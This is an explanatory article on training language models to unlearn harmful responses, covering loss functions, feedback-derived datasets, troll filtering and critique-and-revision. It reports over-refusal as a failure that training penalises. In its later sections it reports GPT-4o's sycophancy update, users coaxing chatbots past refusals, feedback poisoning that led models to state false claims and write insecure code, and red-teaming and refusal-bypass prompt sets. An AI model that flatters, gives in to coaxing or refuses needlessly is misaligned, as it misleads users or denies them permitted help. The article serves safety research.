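# Unlearning harmful outputs of a language model from examples of bad and corrected responses

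## What it means to unlearn a harmful response

Unlearning harmful outputs is a way to make a language model safer after its main training. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues a given text one piece at a time. Some continuations are harmful, such as insults, instructions for a crime, or false medical advice. Developers collect harmful responses and the prompts that produced them, then train the model further to make those responses and similar ones unlikely. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) was among the first papers to develop the method for language models, and later papers still use its version as a baseline.

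### Probabilities, loss and gradient steps

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already stands, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $n$ tokens and $\theta$ for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them):

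$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers use the logarithm of the response's probability, called its log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6.

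The prediction loss is the same number with its sign flipped, 4.6 in this case. A low loss means the model gives the response a high probability. Yao and colleagues compute the loss only on the tokens of the response, so that training targets the model's answers rather than the probability it gives the questions.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss $L$ would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

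$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives gradient ascent, the simplest forgetting method, which raises the loss on a chosen response and so makes that response less likely.

### Why pre-training leaves harmful responses likely

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict web text, and the loss contains no term for harm. If an insult follows a question on a forum page, training the model to predict that page makes it more likely to answer the question with the insult.

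Harmful pages are a small share of the web but still numerous, because the web is very large. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of three common sources of training text, Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They count only pages that promote harm, not those that report or discuss it. They labelled the pages with automated tools, whose main component found 79% of the toxic pages in a hand-labelled sample. When they gave several models open-ended prompts, 26.7% of the 10,376 outputs were harmful.

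Cleaning the training data reduces harmful responses but doesn't eliminate them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered and rewrote harmful web text before training a small model on it, and the success rate of attacks on safety benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This doesn't help a developer who starts from a model someone else has already trained, and *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) calls it unrealistic to remove all harmful content from large training corpora in advance. The three models that Yao and colleagues started with, which were small models from 2022 and 2023 with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to roughly half of the harmful prompts in the test.

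### Negative pairs, corrected triples and the two sets

One of the milder prompts in Yao and colleagues' experiments is a request for insults for someone with smelly hair. The responses in the table are invented examples of what each kind of training data would contain.

| Term | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative pair | A prompt together with a harmful response to it that the model should stop giving | "What are some insults for someone with smelly hair?" with "Tell him a wet dog wants its smell back." |
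| Corrected triple | A prompt, a harmful response to it, and the response that should take its place | The same prompt and insult, with "An insult would only hurt him. A quiet word in private might help." |
| Forget set | All the negative pairs or corrected triples used for unlearning | The hair question along with hundreds or thousands of other harmful exchanges |
| Retain set | Ordinary prompts and responses on which the model's behaviour should stay as it was | "How often should I wash my hair?" with a sensible answer |

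A negative pair doesn't show what the model should answer. The corrected triple adds that answer, but somebody has to write it. The number of harmful answers per prompt can vary, and in *WPN*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) use up to five alongside one harmless answer.

Neither set has to come from the model's own training data. Yao and colleagues point out that the harmful responses don't even have to come from the model that will unlearn them. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that this is because nobody could assemble a forget set that covers all the harmful information in a web-sized corpus. The pairs are samples representing a much larger body of text.

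Papers use the term "negative pair" in two senses. In work on harmful outputs, it usually means a prompt with a bad response. Cen and Zhang (2024) use "negative data pairs" this way in *Response Letter*, a student course project, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the same kind of data as undesirable prompt–response pairs. In contrastive learning, which compares the internal representations of texts (the lists of numbers into which a model converts them), a negative pair is two texts whose representations should end up far apart. Chen and colleagues pair the model's actual response with a known harmful one, while *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) pairs a text to forget with a text to retain. *CALIBURN* (2026) uses "contrastive pairs" differently, for the good and bad responses to one prompt, which are two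 parts of a corrected triple.

The "negative" responses in a dataset may be ones the model should learn to give. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses query-negative pairs, such as a question about the capital of France with the reply that it is not Paris. Its loss makes that reply more likely, which is meant to displace the fact the model should forget. Gradient ascent on the same data would make the reply less likely and push the model back towards Paris.

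### Two goals that share the word "unlearning"

Cao and Yang introduced the term "unlearning" in 2015, before harmful chatbots were a problem, to describe systems that can forget particular data on request. The main purpose of the research came from the right to be forgotten in European privacy law. Suppose a person withdraws consent after a company has trained a model on their records. The company could delete the records and retrain from scratch, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning in this sense means updating the existing model to get the same result with less computation.

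That goal has an exact form. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to delete. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the comparison is between two distributions of possible models. For every set $S$ of models, the definition requires

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. "Retrained" means trained on $D$ without $F$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, nobody could reliably tell from the finished model which route produced it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the retrained model as the field's de facto gold standard, while its title calls for a different focus.

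This standard is the wrong one for harmful responses. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to recognise shapes. If two circles are deleted from its training data and it is retrained, it still recognises circles, because many others remain. Similarly, a model retrained without five hundred particular insults would still have been trained on many more, so a perfect deletion could leave it just as likely to produce insults. And if the negative pairs were never in the training data, retraining without them changes nothing. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* nevertheless names the retrained model as its ideal baseline, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that the harmful prompts may come from outside the training data.

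Unlearning harmful responses means training a model to stop giving responses like the harmful examples, including to similar prompts. Yao and colleagues ask that the model's outputs move as far as possible from the harmful ones. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a stricter definition, in which the result should match a model that never trained on any instance of the behaviour. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every instance, and they exclude general capabilities that have no well-defined set of training examples, which may well include harmfulness as a whole. Yao and colleagues' definition concerns only outputs, so a model could meet it whether training removed the behaviour or only hid it.

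Researchers disagree about which goal should be called "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues would call deletion "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for deletion and use words such as "alignment" or "suppression" for other goals. Papers on harmful outputs still mostly use "unlearning", so the term doesn't reliably show which goal a method is meant to achieve.

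Yoon and colleagues' more useful point is about who sets the target. A deletion request identifies the data to remove, but a request to stop harmful behaviour depends on a policy that somebody has to write. That policy must settle whether a model that refuses to help with bombs should refuse only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry, and whether it should refuse the hair question when a comedy writer asks. Whoever builds the forget set answers these questions, whether or not they have thought about them.

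Which tests make sense also depends on the goal. A common test of deletion is the membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues reject it as a test of whether dangerous behaviour has been removed, because a model could pass it on every example in the forget set and still have the behaviour.

### What a successful result looks like

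Yao and colleagues set four aims. Effectiveness means that the model's response to a prompt in the forget set should differ substantially from the harmful one, and if the prompt is harmful, the new response should not be. Generalization extends the effect to similar prompts that were not in training, such as a request for insults about someone's teeth. Utility means that responses to normal prompts stay as close as possible to the original model's, so advice on washing hair should read much as it did before. The last aim is for unlearning to take far less computation than retraining.

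Stopping harmful outputs is easy if the model doesn't have to remain useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything gives no insults but also no help. Yao and colleagues accept blank or nonsensical replies to harmful prompts, since they train on negative pairs, with no example of a desirable answer. They argue that a single harmful answer can destroy a user's trust, however many good ones surround it, so a developer with little money should stop the harmful answers first. That priority is reasonable, but a string of spaces is a poor reply to a person who asks a worrying question. Corrected triples include a desirable answer, so developers can use them to train the model to give better replies.

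### The comparison with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also makes harmful responses less likely, but it takes more steps than unlearning. It usually starts with ordinary training on good responses that people have written. The model then produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and people judge which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model, which scores responses. They choose its parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces bad responses to training comparisons that lead the reward model to score a bad response highly, so that the language model gives it more often.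 RLHF lowers the probability of an insult indirectly, through these scores, whereas unlearning trains on the insult itself. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that harmful examples are typically easier and cheaper to collect than the positive examples RLHF needs. RLHF, however, provides information about which answers people want.

### The procedure in order

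1. Collect prompts with the harmful responses they drew. These can come from user reports, from red teaming (testers deliberately trying to provoke bad output), or from sampling the model that is to be trained.
2. If the budget allows, write a corrected response for each prompt, which turns the negative pairs into corrected triples. Keep some harmful prompts out of the forget set for testing.
3. Assemble a retain set of ordinary prompts and responses, in the same format as the forget set.
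4. Freeze a copy of the model. This reference model does not change, and it records how the original behaved.
5. Train the model with a forgetting loss on the harmful responses and a second loss that holds its behaviour on the retain set close to that of the reference model. With corrected triples, training also raises the probability of the corrected responses.
6. Test the result on the prompts kept back in step 2. The harmful rate is the share of responses that a judge, human or automated, labels harmful. Further tests look for damage to ordinary answers and for over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A relearning test then trains the model briefly again to see how easily the old behaviour returns.

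## Collecting harmful responses from user reports

Some users of a public chatbot object to its replies by pressing a thumbs-down button, picking a reason from a menu or writing back to complain. Yao and colleagues count such reports among the cheap sources of negative pairs. But a report only records one person's reaction to a reply. Before using it for unlearning, a developer has to find the prompt and check whether the reply was harmful and the report sincere.

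### From a complaint to a negative pair

A negative pair needs all the text the model responded to. Suppose a user asks for insults about someone's hair, then types "and his teeth?" and reports the answer. That question makes no sense as a prompt without the earlier turns, so the developer should recover the full context, including any operator instructions and any search results.

A thumbs-down belongs to one reply, but a written complaint is harder to match to a reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) assumed that each complaint concerned the reply just before it, though they acknowledged that users sometimes mean an earlier one. Complaints are also hard to find among ordinary messages. The researchers labelled 109 conversations from two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, do the same.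 GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out did contain feedback.

The next step is to decide what kind of fault the user is reporting. Some complaints concern only the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan. They used a model to keep only the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9% of them. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's judgments and agreed with 86.1%.

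A reply can be wrong for everyone without being harmful, so a forget set needs a narrower test than whether a reply is wrong. It also has to exclude refusals that users disliked. Someone who wanted an insult may mark down a polite refusal, and if that refusal became a negative pair, training would make the model less likely to refuse. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators always answer a separate question about whether a reply wrongly refuses a request, and they sometimes rewrite poor replies.

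Personal data should be removed before any reviewer reads the conversation. Meta's pipeline checks for identifying details first, using both rules and models. It then converts the prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and prunes prompts whose numbers are close together. It also limits each character to 3% of the conversations. Pruning matters for unlearning because users can report a popular trick for provoking bad replies in a thousand nearly identical copies, which would dominate the training. Near-copies would also spoil the later test if some were in the forget set and others among the test prompts. Meta's first filter would be wrong for unlearning because it removes unsafe conversations along with private ones, and a forget set consists of unsafe conversations.

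### What BlenderBot's users reported

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed figures on how often users report harmful replies. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could mark any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. Users agreed not to enter personal information, and Meta also ran software to remove it.

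The researchers analysed the first three and a half months, which produced 227,637 conversations and about 2.76 million chatbot replies. About 31% of users gave feedback, and they marked down about 2.2% of the replies. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, then rated samples of the replies as good or bad. Three of them rated each reply, and the majority decided its rating.

| Reason the user gave | Share of all replies | Reports per million replies | Share of these that crowdworkers called good |
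|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical | 1.04% | 10,420 | 53.2% |
| Off topic | 0.85% | 8,490 | 38.4% |
| Other | 0.2% | 2,050 | 70.5% |
| Inappropriate | 0.1% | 1,010 | 45.8% |

Fewer than 5% of thumbs-down ratings were for inappropriate replies. Most of the others were for replies that were just poor, so a developer who put every reply with a thumbs-down into the forget set would mostly train the model to avoid nonsense.

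The "inappropriate" label is informative but unreliable. Crowdworkers rated 82.5% of the unmarked replies as good, compared with almost half of the replies that users had called inappropriate. The users weren't necessarily wrong, since a remark can hurt the person it is aimed at and look harmless to three strangers. Xu and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign of how hard conversations are to judge.

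At these rates, a million replies, or about 82,000 conversations, would yield roughly 1,000 reports of inappropriate replies. A separate count in the same paper gives only 2,272 such reports in the whole dataset, or about 820 per million replies. If the developer kept only the replies that crowdworkers also called bad, 450 to 550 would remain. Some of these would be bad for reasons other than harm, and removing duplicates would reduce the number further.

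Users also failed to report most of the inappropriate replies. In a random sample of about 6,000 replies, crowdworkers judged 1.1% inappropriate, or 11,000 per million. The confirmed reports would cover at most one in twenty of these.

Other chatbots will have different reporting rates. BlenderBot 3 had a safety classifier, a second model that replaced replies it judged unsafe with a stock phrase, so users saw only the harmful replies it missed. Users of a chatbot without such a filter would see more harmful replies to report. But a banner on the site warned users of the chatbot's flaws and told them that feedback could improve it, which probably drew more reports than an ordinary product would.

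### Turning written complaints into corrected replies

A complaint sometimes describes the reply the user wanted. In "that was cruel, I only wanted a tactful way to tell him", the second half is a good start on a correction. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) uses such messages to turn bad replies into corrected triples, with the help of two models, a satisfaction classifier and a reply corrector.

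The satisfaction classifier labels replies as good or bad. With only the conversation and the reply as input, its balanced accuracy was about 75%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on good replies and on bad replies, so guessing scores 50%.) Adding the user's next message raised the score to about 95%, since people tend to carry on after a good reply and object after a bad one. But these conversations came from crowdworkers who had to explain what was wrong with every bad reply. On 923 replies from the public BlenderBot 3 site, where users could ignore a bad reply or leave, the classifier scored only 59.7%.

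The reply corrector takes the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint as input and generates a better reply. Shi and colleagues trained it on 1,376 corrections by crowdworkers, and on cases where the chatbot's own next reply was good enough to serve as the correction. For each bad reply, it generates 60 candidates. The satisfaction classifier then selects the one it rates most likely to be good, and the system skips the example if the classifier rates all 60 as bad. The corrector scored 20.2 for word overlap with human corrections when it was given the complaint, and 18.4 when it wasn't.

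Some complaints give the corrector nothing to work with. "You are talking nonsense!" shows that the reply was bad but not what would have been better. To find the correctable cases, the researchers looked at what the chatbot did next in the recorded conversation. They converted the complaint and the chatbot's next reply into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and calculated their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

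A high value means the two texts have similar content, so the chatbot had probably made some use of the complaint and the corrector should be able to use it too. About 62% of cases passed the filter. Filtering made little difference to the final chatbot, whose overlap score rose from 18.0 to 18.5 on new topics and did not improve on familiar ones.

The procedure as a whole worked better than its filter. Crowdworkers rated 33.2% of the original chatbot's replies as good, compared with 41.9% after training that included the corrected replies and 45.5% when the training also used the bad replies as examples to avoid. But these conversations were about poor web searches and clumsy answers, so the results don't show how well the corrector would handle a request for insults.

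Newer models also write better corrections when they can read the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real complaints. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the fault in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without. Another model judged whether each fault was fixed, but on a sample of these real cases it agreed with human reviewers only slightly more often than chance. On replies that the researchers had deliberately damaged, so the fault was known, agreement was high and the complaint still helped both models. Complaints therefore probably help, but the size of the gain on real conversations is uncertain.

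Liu and colleagues had found no such gain. In their LMSYS data, replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the complaint beat replies written from scratch in only 48% of comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute results like this to automated judges. They selected real cases in which only the reply written with the complaint had fixed the fault, and a strong judge model preferred that reply just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. This explanation is incomplete, because their judge had not seen the complaint, whereas the judge used by Liu and colleagues had. A developer who uses a model to check corrected triples should give it the complaint and have people check some of its judgments.

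### False and hostile reports

Some users lie by marking good replies as offensive, or by approving offensive ones to see what the chatbot will learn. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) call these users trolls and the honest ones helpers, and try to tell them apart by their track records.

Their method divides the labelled messages into parts. It trains a classifier on all but one part, compares its predictions with the users' labels on the remaining part, and repeats this until it has checked every label. For a labelled message $x$, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label. One version of the method then calculates

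$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, g(U(x) \setminus x)$$

where $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. The method discards labels with low scores. A doubtful report from someone who is usually right can therefore survive, while the same report from a habitual troll does not.

In the main test, the task was to train a classifier that separates safe from unsafe messages. Half of the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

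| Treatment of the labels | Error rate of the resulting classifier |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 31% |
| Remove suspicious labels one by one | 19% |
| Remove every label from suspicious users | 23% |
| Score each label together with its user's record | 15% |
| Remove the worst users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 12% |
| Remove all troll data with perfect knowledge | 8% |

Removing users entirely did worse than removing individual labels because even trolls are sometimes right, and their correct labels were lost too. None of the methods reduced errors when trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. In that case, the error rate was 21% without filtering, and the method that had done best in the main test raised it to 28%.

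The improvement was smaller on real data. When Xu and colleagues removed unreliable users from the BlenderBot feedback, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. Trolls were probably a smaller problem in this data than honest disagreement.

A classifier that learns from users' labels will learn the wrong lesson if most of those users are trolls. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, avoids this by having several users rate each message and ignoring the text altogether. The statistical method, latent class analysis, sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user says "unsafe" in each group. For a message with labels $z_1, \dots, z_m$ from $m$ users, the probability that it belongs to group $c$ is

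$$P(c \mid z_1, \dots, z_m) \propto P(c) \prod_{u=1}^{m} P(z_u \mid c)$$

Suppose 30% of messages are unsafe, and an honest user says "unsafe" for 86% of the unsafe ones and 9% of the safe ones. If this user calls a message unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe is 80%. Now suppose a troll says "safe" for 73% of unsafe messages and 35% of safe ones. If the troll calls the same message safe, the probability that it is unsafe rises to 90%, because this troll is more likely to say "safe" when a message is unsafe.

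The calculation doesn't show which group is unsafe. Ilagan assumes it is the smaller one, which holds for any decent chatbot. In simulations, the method recovered the true labels accurately even when 90% of the users were trolls, provided they lied consistently. When the trolls labelled at random, the method was inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. It also takes a lot of work from users, who each had to rate about 20 messages, and it shows them other people's conversations. Paid reviewers could do this work instead.

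*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that hostile users can also use feedback to make a model state false claims and write insecure code.

### Harmful replies that users like

Users don't report harmful replies that they wanted. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to coax it into going further. User reports therefore probably miss many replies that harm people outside the conversation.

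Users may also like replies that are bad for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Before the release, automated tests had looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for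 sycophancy and released the update.

OpenAI was using feedback to reward replies in general, but the same bias could get into a forget set. If users mark down a reply because it disagrees with them, and the developer treats every thumbs-down as a harmful reply, unlearning will make honest disagreement less likely. The developer can guard against this by checking each report against a written harm policy.

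Other developers learn from approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that users can add to a reply, because it is clear in meaning, common enough, and associated with long-term satisfaction. Nie and colleagues tested models that predict several signals, including thumbs-downs and written complaints, but kept only the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, because these performed most reliably. These signals suit a company that wants a more engaging chatbot, but none of them identifies harmful replies.

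### How cheap negative pairs are

The BlenderBot figures allow a rough test of the claim that negative examples are "easier and cheaper" to collect than good answers. With three crowdworkers per reply, it would take between five and six judgements to confirm one reported reply as bad. Finding one inappropriate reply by reading at random would take about 270. Reports therefore reduce the reading by a factor of up to fifty, though this slightly overstates the advantage because a confirmed bad reply isn't always harmful. The claim is right for a company that already runs a popular chatbot. A developer without one would have to attract tens of thousands of conversations to get 500 pairs, and would do better to sample harmful responses from the model directly.

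A safer model also gives users fewer harmful responses to report. Xu and colleagues used the feedback to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, and compared the two versions on the public site. Users marked 0.15% of the old model's replies as inappropriate and 0.07% of the new one's. The comparison covered only 957 conversations, so these rates are imprecise.

Labels that are easier to collect can also be less useful for training. A classifier trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users was 80.7% accurate at predicting whether a reply was good, while one trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers was 88.8% accurate.

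Even accurate negative examples may not be enough without corrections. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues took a smaller BlenderBot and added unsafe replies from the public site to its training as examples to avoid. A safety classifier picked these replies, so the result didn't depend on user reports. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%. The model often became incoherent, and its general quality score fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. The researchers then tried stock replies that named the sensitive topic and offered to talk about something else. These came from templates, so they took almost no effort to write. The researchers trained the model to give them after unsafe prompts and to avoid them in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the quality score stayed at 90.4%.

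## Sampling harmful responses from the model and writing corrections

A developer whose chatbot has few users can collect harmful responses by prompting the model and keeping the bad answers. This also covers rare harms that users might take months to report. But the answers come without labels or corrections.

### Where the harmful responses come from

The most direct source of harmful responses is the model to be trained. The developer gathers risky prompts, samples several answers to each, and runs them through a safety classifier. Each flagged answer and its prompt become a negative pair. Yao and colleagues describe this search as highly automatable for a model without safety training.

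Which responses get flagged as harmful depends heavily on the classifier. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared five classifiers on labelled answers, a little under half of them harmful. Of the answers that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged, 96% were harmful, but it found only 5% of the harmful answers. Meta's Llama Guard 2 found 87%. The researchers' own classifier found 94% and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the harmless answers, though it had the advantage of training on similar data.

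Even that classifier would produce a poor forget set if harmful answers were rare. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful. The classifier would flag 470 of them and 38 harmless ones, so 93% of the negative pairs would be correct. If only 50 were harmful, it would flag 47 of them and 73 harmless ones, and three in five pairs would train the model to avoid harmless answers. People or a second classifier should therefore check the flagged answers.

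Red teaming provides prompts that are more likely to draw a harmful answer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used 42,496 prompts from crowdworkers who had tried to make a model say something harmful. They then showed some examples to a pre-trained model, which wrote another 140,335. The crowdworkers' conversations are part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), workers on the red-teaming part picked the more harmful of two responses, to steer the conversation towards harm. Anyone who reuses such data should check whether a label marks the better or the worse response.

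A model that already refuses most harmful requests will yield few negative pairs. The developer can borrow harmful responses from a less restrained model, such as one trained only to be helpful, or can alter the model's internal states while it writes. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a model under opposite instructions, for example to be harmless and to be harmful, and calculated the main direction in which its internal states differed. They then pushed the states one way to produce the preferred response and the other way to produce the rejected one. Each pair took two generations, and the method used up to 48.1% less computation than other methods. They tested the trained models on general answer quality but not harmlessness, so it isn't clear how well these pairs would work in a forget set.

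### A public dataset and its labels

A developer can avoid most of this work by using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. Yao and colleagues took their harmful examples from an early version, and researchers were still training models on the dataset in 2026. The 2024 version has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 prompt–response pairs. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, following human examples for each of 19 categories of harm, from insults to cybercrime. Models based on Meta's Llama then wrote several responses to each prompt. The Peking University team discarded garbled responses and favoured ones that differed from each other.

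People and GPT-4 labelled the responses together. GPT-4 first suggested a label and gave its analysis, and one of 28 paid annotators then decided. The annotators judged the prompt and response as a whole, so a safe answer to a dangerous question counts as safe. A pair is safe only if it is harmless in all 19 categories. Unsafe pairs also have one of three severity levels:

- Minor harm, such as a personal insult, needs no outside help.
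- Moderate harm needs the police, a hospital or another professional body.
- Severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response.

In a second stage, annotators compared two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. GPT-4 then checked 20% of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 80% of the labels passed. A human team checked another 10% and the researchers checked 5 to 10%, both with a pass threshold of 85%.

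Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3% of cases, even though they could see its suggestions. The project manager agreed with the researchers on 88.2%, so even the people who ran the project still disagreed on about one label in eight.

A developer who builds corrected triples from the comparisons may pick a harmful response as the correction. In one published case, the prompt is a request for help breaking into a government database, and both responses explain how. Annotators labelled both as severely harmful but marked one as less harmful. Using that response as the correction would train the model to give hacking advice. The developer can avoid this by using only pairs in which one response is labelled "unsafe" and the other "safe".

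### Who can write the correction

A person can write the corrections, which gives the developer the most control but is the most expensive option. Using a fixed template is the cheapest option but gives the least control. Templates worked well for BlenderBot, but the same sentence can't answer both a request for insults and a question about self-harm.

A stronger model can also write corrections if the developer instructs it to refuse harmful requests and give reasons. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, use a similar method to give small models a personality. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads a list of about ten character traits and writes the preferred response. The small model answers the same prompt without the list, and its answer becomes the rejected response. That answer may be harmless, so a developer who uses this method for unlearning has to check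 that each rejected response is harmful.

The last option is for the model to correct itself, which requires no second model and little human writing.

### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues introduced the best-known version of self-correction in December 2022. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. Each principle consists of an instruction to criticise a response and an instruction to rewrite it. The procedure has six steps:

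1. Give a harmful prompt to a model that was trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
2. Add an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the response. The model writes that using the neighbour's wifi would invade their privacy and might be illegal.
3. Add an instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The model now advises against the plan and warns of legal trouble.
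4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new response with another principle, chosen at random. Bai and colleagues made four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.
5. Delete the critiques and instructions, which leaves the original prompt followed by a revised response.
6. Train a pre-trained model on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions and left out the original harmful responses. For unlearning, the developer would keep the response from step 1 and combine it with the prompt and a revision to form a corrected triple.

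The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness, so one or two revisions are probably enough. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Small models wrote more harmless revisions after a critique, but critiques made little difference for large models. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but not safer.

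Self-correction is less reliable in small models. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the method with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Zhang also added a second stage, in which GPT-4o chose between pairs of the model's responses. The success rate of attacks fell from 71% to 42%, and a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The finished model also kept repeating its closing pleasantries. Zhang traced this to revisions that ended in strings of repeated emojis, which nobody had removed before training.

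*Statutory AI* (2026) tested critique and revision on newer models (Mistral 7B, Qwen 30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash). It reports that the share of harmful answers fell by at least 42 percentage points, and by at least 52 points with a variant based on legal norms. Some revised answers were still harmful, so revisions need the same safety check as any other correction.

A newer approach is to show the model the principles before it answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 writes questions to which a rule of the constitution applies. The open model gpt-oss-20b answers them with the constitution in its instructions and a request to consider it while reasoning. The researchers discard any response whose reasoning or answer conflicts with the constitution. They then train on the remaining questions and answers with the constitution removed, so that the model learns to behave as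 if it were still there. This produces the question and corrected response of each triple, but not the harmful response. To get that, the developer can sample the model without the constitution and keep what a classifier flags.

### NVIDIA's recipe

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, gives a complete recipe that covers both harmful answers and needless refusals.

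The harmful prompts come from four public datasets. Nemotron Content Safety v2 and Gretel Safety Alignment v1 cover harmful subjects, while Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K cover common tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The safe prompts also come from Nemotron Content Safety v2. NVIDIA produces the responses as follows:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A suitable refusal, which the model writes after NVIDIA adds instructions to the prompt | A harmful answer, either to the plain prompt or to a version designed to get past refusals |
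| Safe | An ordinary helpful answer to the plain prompt | A needless refusal, which the model writes because a template tells it to refuse |

Five open models answer every prompt in both ways. NVIDIA filters the results so that preferred responses are safe, and rejected ones are either harmful or needless refusals. It then randomly picks one preferred and one rejected response for each prompt.

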